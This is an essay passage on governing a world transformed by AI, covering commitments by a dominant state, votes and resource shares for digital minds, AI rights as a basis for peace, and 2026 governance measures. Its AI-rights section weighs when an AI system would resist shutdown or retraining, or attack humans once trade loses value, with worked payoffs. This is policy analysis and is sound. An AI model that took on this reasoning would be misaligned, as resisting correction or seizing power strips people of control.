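Concern for its reputation is unlikely to be enough to make the strongest country keep its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a country that dominated the world would have less reason to care what others thought of it. AI might also increase the gains from conquest. If those gains rose from 100 to 1,000, for example, a penalty that had been large enough to deter conquest would no longer do so. The government could also change, and even a sincere promise gives rivals little information about who will be in power later.

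Property held by a third party is more promising. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a country with very advanced AI might take the chips back by force. The host could make this harder by destroying them as soon as the attack began.

Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that work only in defence. For example, a missile could disable itself when it entered a rival's airspace. A weapon that had to recognise who had started a war would be harder to trust, because its owner could fake an attack and an enemy could try to hide a real one. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no large stock of ordinary weapons elsewhere.

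Another idea is a penalty that takes effect automatically. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included something similar. UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in 2025, and the sanctions returned despite Iran's objections. But Iran was much weaker than the countries enforcing them. An automatic penalty against the strongest state would work only if that state couldn't disable it.

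Promises that only partly reassure a rival could still prevent a war. Suppose a rival sees a 70 per cent chance that AI could provide an overwhelming advantage, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then overrun the rival. The combined danger is about 34 per cent, above the 20 per cent at which attacking first seems worthwhile. If American promises reduced the last figure from 70 to 40 per cent, the danger would fall just below 20 per cent. Even a few years of peace might give others time to catch up.

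This makes restraint a reasonable way to reduce the risk of war, but a poor way to limit a power that already dominates. Only a few of the methods would work without that power's goodwill, and those depend on technology that doesn't exist. Promises to respect other countries' independence would also not help the people or animals those countries mistreated.

### Sharing the world with digital minds

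All these arrangements are between people or states that people run. If digital minds came to matter morally, or gained power of their own, the world would also need rules between different kinds of mind. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses this and argues that some digital minds might get far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources, and that their numbers could grow extremely fast.

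Fast copying would greatly strain the principle of one mind, one vote. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives the vote to one digital mind, which doubles its number of copies every day. The copies would outnumber the human voters after 27 days. The country could forbid copying before elections, but slower growth would eventually have the same result. It could make all the copies share the original's single vote, which would remove the advantage of copying. But copies that had lived apart for 50 years might disagree about everything, and it would be hard to justify giving a million of them the same say as one human.

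Separate chambers might work better. Humans could elect one and digital minds the other, and each chamber could block laws that harmed its voters. This would resemble Madison's divided legislature, and each side would keep its veto no matter how many minds the other side had. But it could lead to permanent deadlock, and it would leave out animals unless somebody represented them in a third chamber. A veto would also give one side little protection if the other controlled the police and the army.

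Shulman and Bostrom thought a generous compromise might be possible. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, someone who wanted to maximise total wellbeing would get almost everything they wanted. Humans might also do very well, because the economy could grow so much that 0.01 per cent of it would be more than they have now. But this division looks hard to protect, because beings with 99.99 per cent of the resources could take the rest whenever they liked, so humans would depend on their goodwill.

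Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed a different basis for peace in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). An AI system that people can switch off or retrain at any time has little to lose by resisting them, and people who fear resistance have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein would give suitable AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and go to court. Both sides could then gain from trade and would lose those gains if they fought.

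Suppose trade with humans is worth 10 a year to an AI system, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the relationship ends. Continuing to trade is worth 100 on average, so the system should prefer it to an attack that would gain it 60 at once. But if human work lost half its value to the system, trade would be worth only 50, and the attack would be worth more. Rights of this kind are therefore most likely to prevent an attack while AI systems need people. These rights would also let AI systems gain wealth legally, and might eventually shift power away from humans without any attack.

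Forethought likewise suggests that rights to good treatment and to payment for work would reduce an AI system's incentive to take over. It adds that such rights would probably need international agreement, since a country that paid its AI systems would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't, and that compliance would be very hard to verify. MacAskill also thinks AI rights are a good subject for temporary laws, because nobody yet knows which rules are best. Temporary laws are sensible for humans, but an AI system whose rights were due to expire might want to act before they did. A law that guaranteed some basic rights and left the rest open to revision would reduce this danger.

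### What exists in October 2026

A few of these proposals have partial counterparts. Some developers have published rules against helping people concentrate power. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 requires its Claude models to refuse to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. It covers Anthropic's general-purpose models but not every specialised one. As long as the training works, such rules can constrain customers who object to them, but a developer that objects can rewrite the rules or train another model.

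On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Outside auditors could find problems that a company had missed or hidden, but a company that disliked their findings could ignore them or withdraw from the accord.

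State laws are stronger, though they mostly require disclosure. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans, including how they use outside assessors, and report serious incidents. It doesn't require an independent audit. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), and WXXI News reported in October that developers must register from November. These laws can bind an unwilling company but not a foreign government or the US military, and Congress could override them.

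The two leading states have so far agreed only to talk. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported the plan in September, after Trump met Xi Jinping. The plan includes a channel for discussing AI incidents, and the next exchange is due by November. The channel could prevent a false alarm from leading to an attack, which is one of the main dangers of deterrence by sabotage. But neither government can use it to make the other stop an AI project, and no court or international body could force either to stop.
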